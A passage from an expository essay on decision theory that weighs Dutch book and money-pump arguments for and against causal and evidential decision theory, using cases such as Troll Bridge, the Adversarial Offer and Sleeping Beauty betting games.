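q × (90 − 10 − 80q) = 80q(1 − q) dollars.

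This comes to $20 when q is 0.5, $7.20 when q is 0.1 and 79 cents when q is 0.01. It falls to nothing when q is zero, and an agent that follows CDT has every reason to set q to zero, because M is always $10 better. Once the agent is certain of M, both calculations give M a value of $20. They still give L different values, but Demski's bookmaker can't exploit a confident two-boxer this way, because he cannot sell a contract on an act that the agent is sure it won't perform.

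Demski has offered several reasons why an agent should not be so certain. An agent learning by trial may need to explore by taking each option at random now and then. Another reason applies to agents that reason by proof about their own programs. If such an agent proves that it will not take a $10 note, it can also prove that taking the note would bring it nothing, since a false supposition implies anything, and it might then leave the note for that reason. To prevent this, the agent can follow a *chicken rule* and refuse any act that it can prove it will take. If its logic is consistent, it can then never prove what it will do. Demski also appeals to the principle that one should not give zero probability to anything one has not refuted. He admits that these reasons affect only how widely the argument applies.

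The result is weaker for acts with zero probability. The bookmaker pays the agent a little to accept a contract that will look bad under do(a), and later offers to cancel it for a fee. CDT ranks doing a and paying to cancel above doing a and keeping the contract. But the agent does neither, because a has zero probability, so the contract lapses and the bookmaker loses his initial payment.

The bets must also not influence the agent's choice. A contract that pays if the agent does a could give it a reason to do a, which would change the probabilities used to set the price. Demski proposes shrinking the contract, to a thousandth of its size if necessary, until it matters less than any difference in value between the acts. He concedes that this fails when two acts are exactly tied, as the traveller's two cities are at even odds.

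The argument still works in the Damascus case despite the tie. If q is now the traveller's credence for Aleppo, the causal expectation is 10.4 − 9.8q for going there and selling the contract, and 0.6 + 9.8q for staying and selling it. These add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. Going to Aleppo and keeping the contract is worth only 5, and staying and keeping it is worth 0.5 less than staying and selling it. The best option therefore always includes the sale, however the contract shifts his credences.

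Demski stipulates that buying the contract doesn't influence the later choice in any other way and has no terrible side effects according to the agent's causal beliefs. Ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same kind of assumption, for example that betting against rain doesn't make rain more likely. He thinks anyone who accepts that such a situation is possible has accepted that CDT is open to a Dutch book.

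The last assumption is that the agent uses causal expectations only for its current choice. If it also applied do() to its future acts, as Everitt and colleagues' rule requires, it would value the contract at zero beforehand and never buy it. The objection to that rule in the opt-out case applies here too.

CDT is a rule for choosing and not for forming beliefs, so the traveller never believes that his chance of survival is 50%. But the sale is part of what he chooses, and under CDT he should choose it.

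Readers who share Levi's view that deliberating agents have no act credences will reject the opening purchase. Demski asks them to imagine an imp on the agent's shoulder that predicts the agent's actions without influencing them. The imp's predictions should obey the laws of probability, and Demski sees no reason why the agent's own predictions should be different. He acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The imp never has to act, so it never reaches the point at which the agent sells.

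### Agents that explore at random

Alex Mennen asks how an agent with a deterministic decision rule can give positive probability to several acts. Suppose exploration is the source. In the small Newcomb game, the agent settles on M, but a random device makes it take L one time in a hundred. Suppose also that the predictor foresees the device as well as it foresees everything else. (If nobody could foresee it, a random choice of L would be no evidence about the forecast, and the gap between the two expectations would vanish.)

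A contract on L is worth 79 cents in advance, and the agent buys it for 50. Once the agent settles on M, it sells the contract for 25 cents, because the contract is void if the agent takes M. In the rare round when the device picks L, the agent has no reason to sell. The causal expectation of L describes what would happen if the agent chose L deliberately, so it doesn't apply when the device has overridden the agent's choice. The agent keeps the contract, which then pays $79.20 on average. The agent gains about 54 cents a round on average, and the bookmaker loses money by buying back void contracts.

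Demski replies, "The agent isn't dutch-booked, but CDT recommends a dutch book." He argues that CDT is a standard for judging any agent's options, including an explorer's, and that it ranks taking L and selling the contract above taking L and keeping it. This concedes a good deal to Mennen, because the agent no longer faces a sure loss. The remaining objection is to how CDT ranks two versions of an act the agent did not choose, and a causal theorist who trusts do() will see nothing wrong with that ranking.

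Mennen also considers an agent that is unsure because it expects to learn something before it acts. The contract must then specify whether C is the causal expectation today or at the time of action. If C is today's expectation, the agent will judge the contract by a different expectation when it acts, and may not want to sell. If C is the later expectation, the contract has value only if the agent takes an action that looks second-best at that time. The agent knows it won't, so it doesn't buy.

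Demski agrees that the argument covers only acts that still have positive probability just before the decision. He thinks there are many such acts, because a program that follows a fixed rule can be unable to predict what the rule will recommend until it has finished calculating. He also relaxes the standard for agents with limited computing power. They will inevitably lose some money to clever bookmakers, but a bookmaker with limited resources should not be able to take unlimited amounts from them. By this standard, the two expectations may differ for a while, and by more for rare acts, but they should converge for acts that keep a reasonable probability.

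The traveller is unsure what he will do even without a random device or a slow computer, so Demski's recipe is most convincing in the unstable cases that are already a problem for CDT, and least convincing in Newcomb's problem.

### Learning something, or knowing already

Another reply is that selling the contract is reasonable because the agent has gained information. When it evaluates going to Aleppo, it takes for granted that it goes to Aleppo, which it didn't know when it bought the contract. Demski answers that nothing except thinking has happened between the purchase and the choice, and that considering an act is not the same as learning that one will do it.

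He adds that new information could not justify the sale anyway. An agent may buy a bet, hear bad news and sell at a loss, but if it knows beforehand that it will sell whatever the news is, it should not buy. The traveller's figures support this. The contract would be worth 4.9 if he learned that he was going to Aleppo and nothing if he learned that he was staying, which average to the 2.45 he started with. No ordinary news about his choice could make the contract worthless in both cases, so the change must come from do().

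A defender of CDT may say instead that a rational agent knows what it will do from how it ranks its options. The recipe then applies only to the act the agent takes, on which CDT and EDT agree. Demski accepts this, but he points out that it rules out the usual account of the man in Damascus, who cannot follow CDT while being certain which city he will choose. He also thinks that real agents are rarely certain of their choices.

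He also replies that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to people who don't always follow it. Defenders of CDT also rely on this when they use Fisher's smoking gene against EDT, since it is hard to see how a consistent follower of either theory could be someone whose genes decide whether they smoke. This is a fair point about the debate, but it only supports a criticism of CDT's advice to the undecided, and a two-boxer who has already decided still loses nothing.

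Demski also considers the objection that a Dutch book against CDT is nothing special because both theories change their advice over time. He argues that EDT is consistent over time whenever payoffs depend only on the acts an agent actually performs, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. If the possible histories are drawn as a tree, choosing an act leads down one branch and leaves the payoffs on all the others unchanged. When the agent evaluates a later choice from the start, it therefore multiplies each option's later conditional expectation by the probability of reaching that choice, which cannot change which option is best. The original Newcomb problem meets this condition on payoffs, but the version with transparent boxes does not.

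### Agreement without EDT

Demski concludes that an act's causal expectation should equal its conditional expectation whenever the agent gives the act positive probability just before choosing. He means this to cover any rule for supposing acts, including rules that follow logical rather than causal connections. The argument doesn't imply that agents should calculate by conditioning, and it doesn't constrain acts with zero probability.

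He had been moving towards this view for some time. According to *CDT=EDT?*, he began in mid-2017 to doubt his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causation. He later wrote in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that he had held the view partly for lack of other coherent proposals, though he no longer endorses that piece's particular direction.

One of Demski's own examples, XOR Blackmail, counts against it. *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* derives the agreement for a class of causal graphs, but opens with a warning about this case. A predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, but has no effect on whether there are any. Demski grants that causation seems to mean something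 here that a follower of EDT could not discover by experiment.

Experience alone may not make the two expectations equal either. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a repeated Newcomb problem in which one box holds $1 and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expected one-boxing. A causal theorist one-boxes as an experiment, finds $10, and concludes that the predictor expected this, so taking both boxes would have paid $11. Because they did not take both, nothing they observe can refute this conclusion, and after a hundred such rounds they may still believe that each one cost them $1. Demski regards this as a pathological way to learn and wants further constraints on do() to rule it out.

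Demski resists the obvious way to get agreement, replacing do() with conditioning, because of *Troll Bridge*, a problem whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, making crossing worth −10. An earlier version without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has two acts, one worth 10 if standard arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other worth 5.

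In the version that troubles EDT, the agent gives zero probability to anything it can refute. It has a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing zero probability, and wade if it gives wading zero probability. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher conditional expectation, and wades if there is a tie. The troll counts crossing as dumb only if the chicken rule caused it. The agent can then reason as follows:

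1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. Given the proof, the conditional expectation of crossing cannot be higher than that of wading, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.
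5. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove a statement of this form, "if there is a proof of S, then S", can also prove S. So the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10.

The agent wades, and it would do so even if the penalty for an explosion were only a millionth, because it is certain that crossing would cause one. Yet if it had crossed because crossing looked good, the troll would have left the bridge alone. Random exploration doesn't help, since the troll can treat an exploratory crossing as dumb too. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

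One reader thought the reasoning sane, since an agent that can prove it would be crazy to cross has a reason not to. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would make it and a madman would play the rest of the game badly. But the player can't know whether a move is mad before working out its consequences. The EDT agent in *Troll Bridge* makes the same mistake when it treats crossing as a symptom of being crazy.

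An agent with a separate do() can avoid this. Its causal expectation for crossing can stay at 10 even on the supposition that it has proved the opposite. The proof then fails at step 2, because the agent might be crossing because crossing looks good, in which case the troll does nothing. Without the proof, the conditional expectation of crossing can also be 10. The two expectations then differ only under a supposition that never comes true, so Demski's bookmaker has no gap to exploit.

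A troll could punish agents for using a causal expectation that differs from the conditional one. Demski replies that such a troll would blow up the bridge for anyone who departed from EDT. Since followers of EDT don't cross, crossing would never be safe, and agents would be right to wade. A more worrying troll would punish an inconsistency in whatever reasoning the agent uses for do(). If that reasoning resembles ordinary logic, the agent can repeat the proof inside it and will wade. Demski proposes having do() obey very few logical rules. But it must obey enough of them to match conditioning whenever an act has positive probability, and he has not constructed a version that meets both requirements.

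## Does a predictable loss show that the theory is wrong?

Ahmed argues that CDT is wrong because its followers are guaranteed to lose in some series of choices. This inference needs support, because people can also lose money through bad luck, cheating or false beliefs without choosing irrationally. Even in a fair game, the losers may have had worse opportunities than the winners, or no control over the act that would have prevented the loss. And if followers of EDT also lose under the same rules, the losses are no reason to prefer EDT.

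### Ruling out a rigged game

In a fair test, the agent knows the rules, may decline the bets, and has as much information as the bookmaker. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, adds that the process of offering the bets must not use information that the agent lacks. An example from Hitchcock shows why. Experimenters wake Sleeping Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She is a "thirder", so she gives heads a probability of a third whenever she wakes. On Sunday she pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. On Monday she pays 20 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. She spends 35 in total and gets back 30 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

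But Beauty doesn't know what day it is when she wakes, so somebody else has to make sure she gets the second offer only on Monday. If she also got it on Tuesday, she would gain 5 on tails. If she knows the offer comes only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. She then gives tails a probability of a half and declines. So the loss depends on keeping her ignorant of the scheme. A buyer in the Adversarial Offer, by contrast, can know exactly how the seller decided what to put in the boxes, and CDT still ranks buying one of them above declining.

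Oesterheld and Conitzer give causal theorists a reason to take such losses seriously. CDT is a refinement of expected utility theory, and some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. It would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility and then ignore them when they are applied to CDT. A causal theorist could accept expected utility on other grounds, but would then have to give up some of the best-known arguments for it.

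### Why one-boxers are richer

The oldest monetary argument against CDT compares average winnings and doesn't involve a bookmaker. Weatherson quotes a version by Ahmed and Huw Price. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem win more on average than two-boxers, and everyone can see this, so one-boxing foreseeably does better. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

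Causal theorists reply that the averages compare people in different situations. In Gallow's small game, a player who takes box L has usually turned down $110 for $100, and a player who takes box M has usually taken $10 when the alternative was nothing. The first player ends up richer only because the predictor made more money available. Gallow states the reply as the claim that having greater opportunities for wealth is no sign of rationality.

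Evidential theorists can answer that the player's own choice is the best available evidence about which pond it is. This is true, and causal theorists accept it, but they deny that it is a reason to choose L. The argument from riches therefore tends to persuade only people who already think that such evidence should guide choice.

The reply about opportunities works because a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have had the million. It works less well when the loser could have had what the winner got. In the Adversarial Offer, people who decline get $0. The buyer could also have declined and gotten $0, whatever the seller predicted, so he cannot say that this outcome was available only to other people.

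The swapping game is harder to judge. Schwarz argues that the set-up disfavours followers of CDT, and denies that they brought this on themselves through their first-stage choices. The unfavourable set-up explains why they usually have a bill to get rid of, but not why they lose $60, since they could have named the second box at the start and kept it. A causal theorist therefore has to show that this cheaper series of acts was not really available to the agent.

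### Controlling one act at a time

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends CDT by trying to show that a predictable loss does not prove the theory wrong. Schwarz accepts that an agent should not choose an act if it knows of a better one, because a rational agent makes the most of its present situation. But Schwarz argues that the agent controls only its present act, and should treat its later acts like those of another person.

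A similar principle for groups would clearly be wrong. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma face the same payoffs as the two identical programs in the earlier case. If both defect, each would have done better if both had cooperated, and better still if only the other had cooperated. Neither could have brought about these outcomes alone, so on Schwarz's view they are irrelevant to what each should have done.

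The same reasoning applies to regret. In Newcomb Insurance, an agent that takes one box and bets that the forecast was right usually ends up with $125. It may think it should have taken both boxes, because it could then have bet that the forecast was wrong and won $175. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls this loose talk. If the agent had taken both boxes, it would still have bet that the forecast was right and ended up with $25.

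Schwarz also uses control to explain why CDT would give different advice if the agent made both choices at once. The agent would then control both acts, whereas an agent who makes the choices at different times controls only one act at a time.

This explains Monday's payment in the opt-out case well. The buyer can't decide on Monday what he will do on Tuesday, so he pays to keep himself away from the boxes, as a gambler might pay a friend to hold his wallet. But the criticism then applies to his choice on Tuesday, when he has full control over whether to buy a box. In the single offer, the loss can't be blamed on a later self. Oesterheld and Conitzer urge caution about judging theories by series of decisions and think the subject needs more research, but they point out that someone who refuses to consider such cases still has to account for the single offer.

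Oesterheld and Conitzer also doubt that the buyer has a good reason to see the purchase differently on the two days. In the changes of plan they accept, some event separates the two perspectives, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem or the agent's first sight of transparent boxes. They find no such event between Monday and Tuesday. They add that people often defend other changes of plan by arguing that these can't lead to a sure loss, but this one does.

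Schwarz could reply that the buyer gains control over the purchase on Tuesday, which gives him a reason to start deliberating about it. But he gains no control over what is in the boxes, so it is hard to see why the purchase should now look 75 cents better than it did on Monday. A causal theorist can say that the buyer should set aside the evidence from his own choice while he is choosing, but this is the instruction that critics of CDT reject. The control defence shows that a bad series of choices need not involve a bad plan, since nobody chose the series as a whole, but it does not show that each choice was good.

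### A tragedy of the commons within one person

Gallow defends the $60 payment with a similar idea. An agent that cannot bind its later selves is like a group of agents who cannot coordinate. Its loss is a tragedy of the commons, in which a series of rational acts can lead to predictable ruin.

In a typical tragedy of the commons, two herders share a field. Each may add a cow, which is worth 3 to its owner but eats grass worth 2 to each herder. Each gains 1 by adding a cow, whatever the other does, but if both add one, each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1.

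Schwarz agrees that later selves are like separate agents but objects that herders who cared only about the total would never have this problem. Another cow changes the total by 3 − 4 = −1, so neither would add one. In the swapping game, the agent cares about its total winnings both when it names a box and when it decides whether to swap. Schwarz therefore thinks the loss must have another explanation, and prefers to say that the game disfavours followers of CDT.

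The objection correctly identifies a difference between the agent and the herders, but shared aims do not always prevent a poor result. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes a game in which experimenters wake Beauty three times and make her forget each waking. Each time, she presses a left or a right button. Her total payoff depends on how often she presses the right one:

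| Right presses | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose Beauty thinks she makes the same choice at both of the other wakings. If she presses left both times, pressing right now raises the total from $200 to $300. If she presses right both times, pressing right now raises it from $0 to $100. So if she follows CDT, she presses right, and because the wakings are all alike, she does so every time and gets $100. A follower of EDT would always press left and get $200. Beauty gets half that by following CDT, even though all three of her "selves" want to maximize the same total.

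Schwarz might point out that this result depends on Beauty being unable to choose independently at each waking. If she could press right with a probability of about 0.15 at each waking, independently of the others, she would average about $221 and would never have a causal reason to do anything else. But predictors profit from agents whose choices are not independent of the predictions, so the causal theorist can't rely on this remedy in the swapping game.

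Conitzer concludes instead that winnings can be a poor guide to whether someone has reasoned well. In a second version of the game, a biased coin lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, Beauty plays as before. On tails, she gets $100 for each press of the left button instead. If she gives heads the correct probability of 99%, she always presses right and averages $99. If she mistakenly gives it 1%, she always presses left and averages 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = $201, so she earns more with the wrong belief. A critic could blame CDT for Beauty's low winnings when her beliefs are correct, but Conitzer is not willing to reject the theory on this evidence.

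Gallow's comparison with separate agents explains why the agent cannot arrange in advance to refuse the swap, but it doesn't show why the agent should pay for a swap it can turn down without anyone's cooperation. People who keep the box they named average $0, while people who pay for the next one average −$60. A causal theorist will dismiss these averages for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem, and that reason doesn't depend on the comparison with a commons. The defence of the payment therefore still depends on the argument for taking the box that is better under every forecast.

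Some philosophers think that rationality requires people to carry out a good plan once they have formed it. Gallow points out that followers of both causal decision theory and evidential decision theory (EDT) can accept or reject this requirement. If they accept it, neither group needs to make the payments that lead to a predictable loss. If they reject it, both are open to losses, so a fair comparison has to include EDT's losses too.

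### What followers of EDT lose

In Gallow's story about the orphan Oliver, which follows an argument by Ian Wells, an agent that uses EDT gives up $60 of Oliver's money to avoid hearing what is in the boxes. Yet listening and then taking L anyway would have left Oliver $60 better off under either forecast. The agent pays because it knows that it would not take L once it had heard the contents.

This resembles Monday's payment by the buyer, except that Oliver's report is a real event between the two perspectives. An evidential theorist can therefore defend the change of mind as Oesterheld and Conitzer do when the boxes are transparent. Paying $60 to avoid true and relevant information still looks bad, but causal theorists should be careful with this criticism. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) notes in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that orthodox CDT, like EDT, can forbid an agent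 to collect free evidence when collecting it is a sign of something the agent cannot influence.

Even after the payment, followers of EDT in Oliver's story average $30, while followers of CDT average only $20. But in Wells's own two-stage game, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT. As Weatherson describes it, a follower of EDT would otherwise make a choice in the second stage that looks bad from the first stage on any plausible theory, so they pay in the first stage to prevent it, which a follower of CDT doesn't need to do.

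Ahmed replies that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence in the first stage about what they will do later, so their situations are not equivalent. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, the argument from riches fails in the very case it was designed for. Gallow objects to Wells that in Pay or A, a follower of CDT also makes $60 less than a follower of EDT, whatever the predictor forecast, so a causal theorist who endorses Wells's argument must give up Minimal CDT as well.

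### A game that makes evidentialists poorer

Weatherson then offers a game in which the agents have the same expectations when they come to differ. A fair coin lands, and Chooser sees the result but Demon doesn't. Chooser says "Up" or "Down", and Demon, having heard this, guesses how the coin landed. Demon wins by guessing correctly. Before the game, Demon also makes an almost perfect prediction of what Chooser will say after each result. Chooser's payoffs are:

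| Coin and Chooser's word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should say "Up", because it pays at least 40 and "Down" pays nothing. The theories differ after tails. If Demon expects Chooser to say "Up" both times, the word carries no information and Demon guesses at random. If Chooser then says "Down", Demon is surprised and also guesses at random. If Demon instead expects "Down" after tails, it takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. After tails, Chooser's expected payoffs are therefore:

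| | Demon expected "Up" | Demon expected "Down" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say "Up" | (40 + 28) / 2 = 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | (0 + 44) / 2 = 22 | 44 |

A follower of EDT compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". This agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory adds up the rows and says "Up", because 74 is more than 66. Demon learns nothing from either word, so all four outcomes of saying "Up" are equally likely, and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

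Not every causal theorist would win this much. Both words are equilibria after tails, and Arntzenius's theory agrees with EDT about which is better. Other causal theories permit either word, or make the choice depend on what Chooser initially expects to say. Weatherson makes clear that the comparison is with one family of causal theories.

Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, followers of EDT would average more than followers of Gallow's theory. But that payoff is available only after heads, when followers of both theories say "Up". It therefore determines which theory makes its followers richer, even though the theories disagree only about what to say after tails. An evidential theorist who tells Chooser to ignore that payoff after tails can't consistently use it to decide which theory is correct.

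This is a strong objection to ranking theories by average winnings over a whole game, but it has less force against the Adversarial Offer. In Weatherson's game, someone who follows EDT gives up no money and, after tails, gets the highest payoff still available. In the Adversarial Offer, someone who buys a box pays a dollar in a single decision when refusing would have cost nothing.

### Sure losses for Sleeping Beauty

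Conitzer describes a sure loss for followers of EDT. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, Beauty may pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she may pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it landed on "opposite". If she accepts every bet, her results are:

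| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday's bet | 42 − 20 = 22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 1 on average, so she takes it on either theory. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. These three cases are equally likely, so she gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. If she follows CDT, she values the bet in front of her at 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses it.

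A follower of EDT treats her choice as evidence of what she does in a black room, where everything about the bet is the same. If the coin landed on "opposite", accepting now means accepting twice, for a gain of 18. She values accepting at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4,

so she accepts, and does the same in a black room. Her mistake is to count the bets in black rooms selectively. Waking in a white room rules out the case in which she sees a black room and then a grey one, which is the only case in which accepting in a black room loses money.

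Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer thinks this implausible, since someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly will expect her to be kind to people on her right. One can also stipulate that a brain examination has shown that the colour of the room does not affect Beauty's decisions.

The loss doesn't require amnesia either. Conitzer replaces the two rooms with two Beauties, psychological twins who share an account and want to maximise its value. Each treats her choice as evidence of the other's, and together they lose 2. Conitzer grants that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one person. But the twins have the same aims, so the example shows again that shared aims don't protect a group from loss. Conitzer considers the argument a serious blow to EDT. It does not apply,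 however, to cases where the choice is evidence about a predictor or a medical condition, and an evidential theorist might try to restrict the theory to those cases.

In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the danger depends on how a theory of choice combines with a theory of belief. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, sets out two Dutch books that show this. Leaving out the tiny bonuses that make Beauty strictly prefer to accept, they are:

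| | Sunday: heads / tails | Each waking: heads / tails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitchcock's bets | −15 / 15 | 10 / −10 | −5 |
| Briggs's bets | 15 / −15 | −20 / 5 | −5 |

The bets at each waking occur once on heads and twice on tails. A "halfer", who gives heads a probability of a half when she wakes, finds Hitchcock's bet fair if she follows CDT. If she follows EDT, she expects to accept it twice on tails, so she values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and refuses. A thirder who follows EDT values Briggs's bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she accepts it if a small bonus is added. A thirder who follows CDT counts the gain of 5 on tails only once and refuses.

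Zhang uses this contrast to argue for the halfer's answer. CDT makes halfers lose, but Zhang thinks CDT is the wrong theory for this problem, partly because Beauty may not have made her other choice yet. Zhang also denies that Hitchcock's loss is certain, because a Beauty who foresaw it could refuse to take part. Refusing would avoid the loss if leaving were free. But on Sunday she expects to lose 5 by staying, so the experimenters could charge her any amount below 5 to leave, as the seller did on Monday.

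The pairing that Zhang favours is not safe in general, since evidential halfers and evidential thirders both lose in Conitzer's coloured-rooms example. Thirders who follow CDT are better protected, because Conitzer proves that they maximise their expected total whenever each choice adds a separate amount to it and doesn't affect later wakings. Any Dutch book against them, such as the one published in 2020, must therefore break at least one of these conditions. Each of the four pairings loses for certain in some version of the problem, so a sure loss alone can't show which of them is correct.

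### Inconsistency in other theories

In a 2018 talk, Gerard Rothfus used an example of Skyrms's to argue that followers of EDT are little better than followers of CDT at remaining consistent over time. Rothfus's subsequent article, *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (*Theory and Decision*, December 2024), extends this criticism to every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates, given the critics' own assumptions about belief.

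A critic who rejects CDT for inconsistency over time must therefore explain how a better theory would avoid it. The critic could give up one of the postulates or dispute the assumptions about belief. If neither seems acceptable, the remaining possibility is that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. In that case, a guaranteed loss in a series of choices is not enough for Ahmed to conclude that CDT is false.

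The result doesn't help a causal theorist defend buying a box in the single Adversarial Offer, because the buyer makes only one decision, which can't be inconsistent with an earlier or later one. The theorist has to show that buying is better than keeping the dollar, even though people who buy a box lose money on average.
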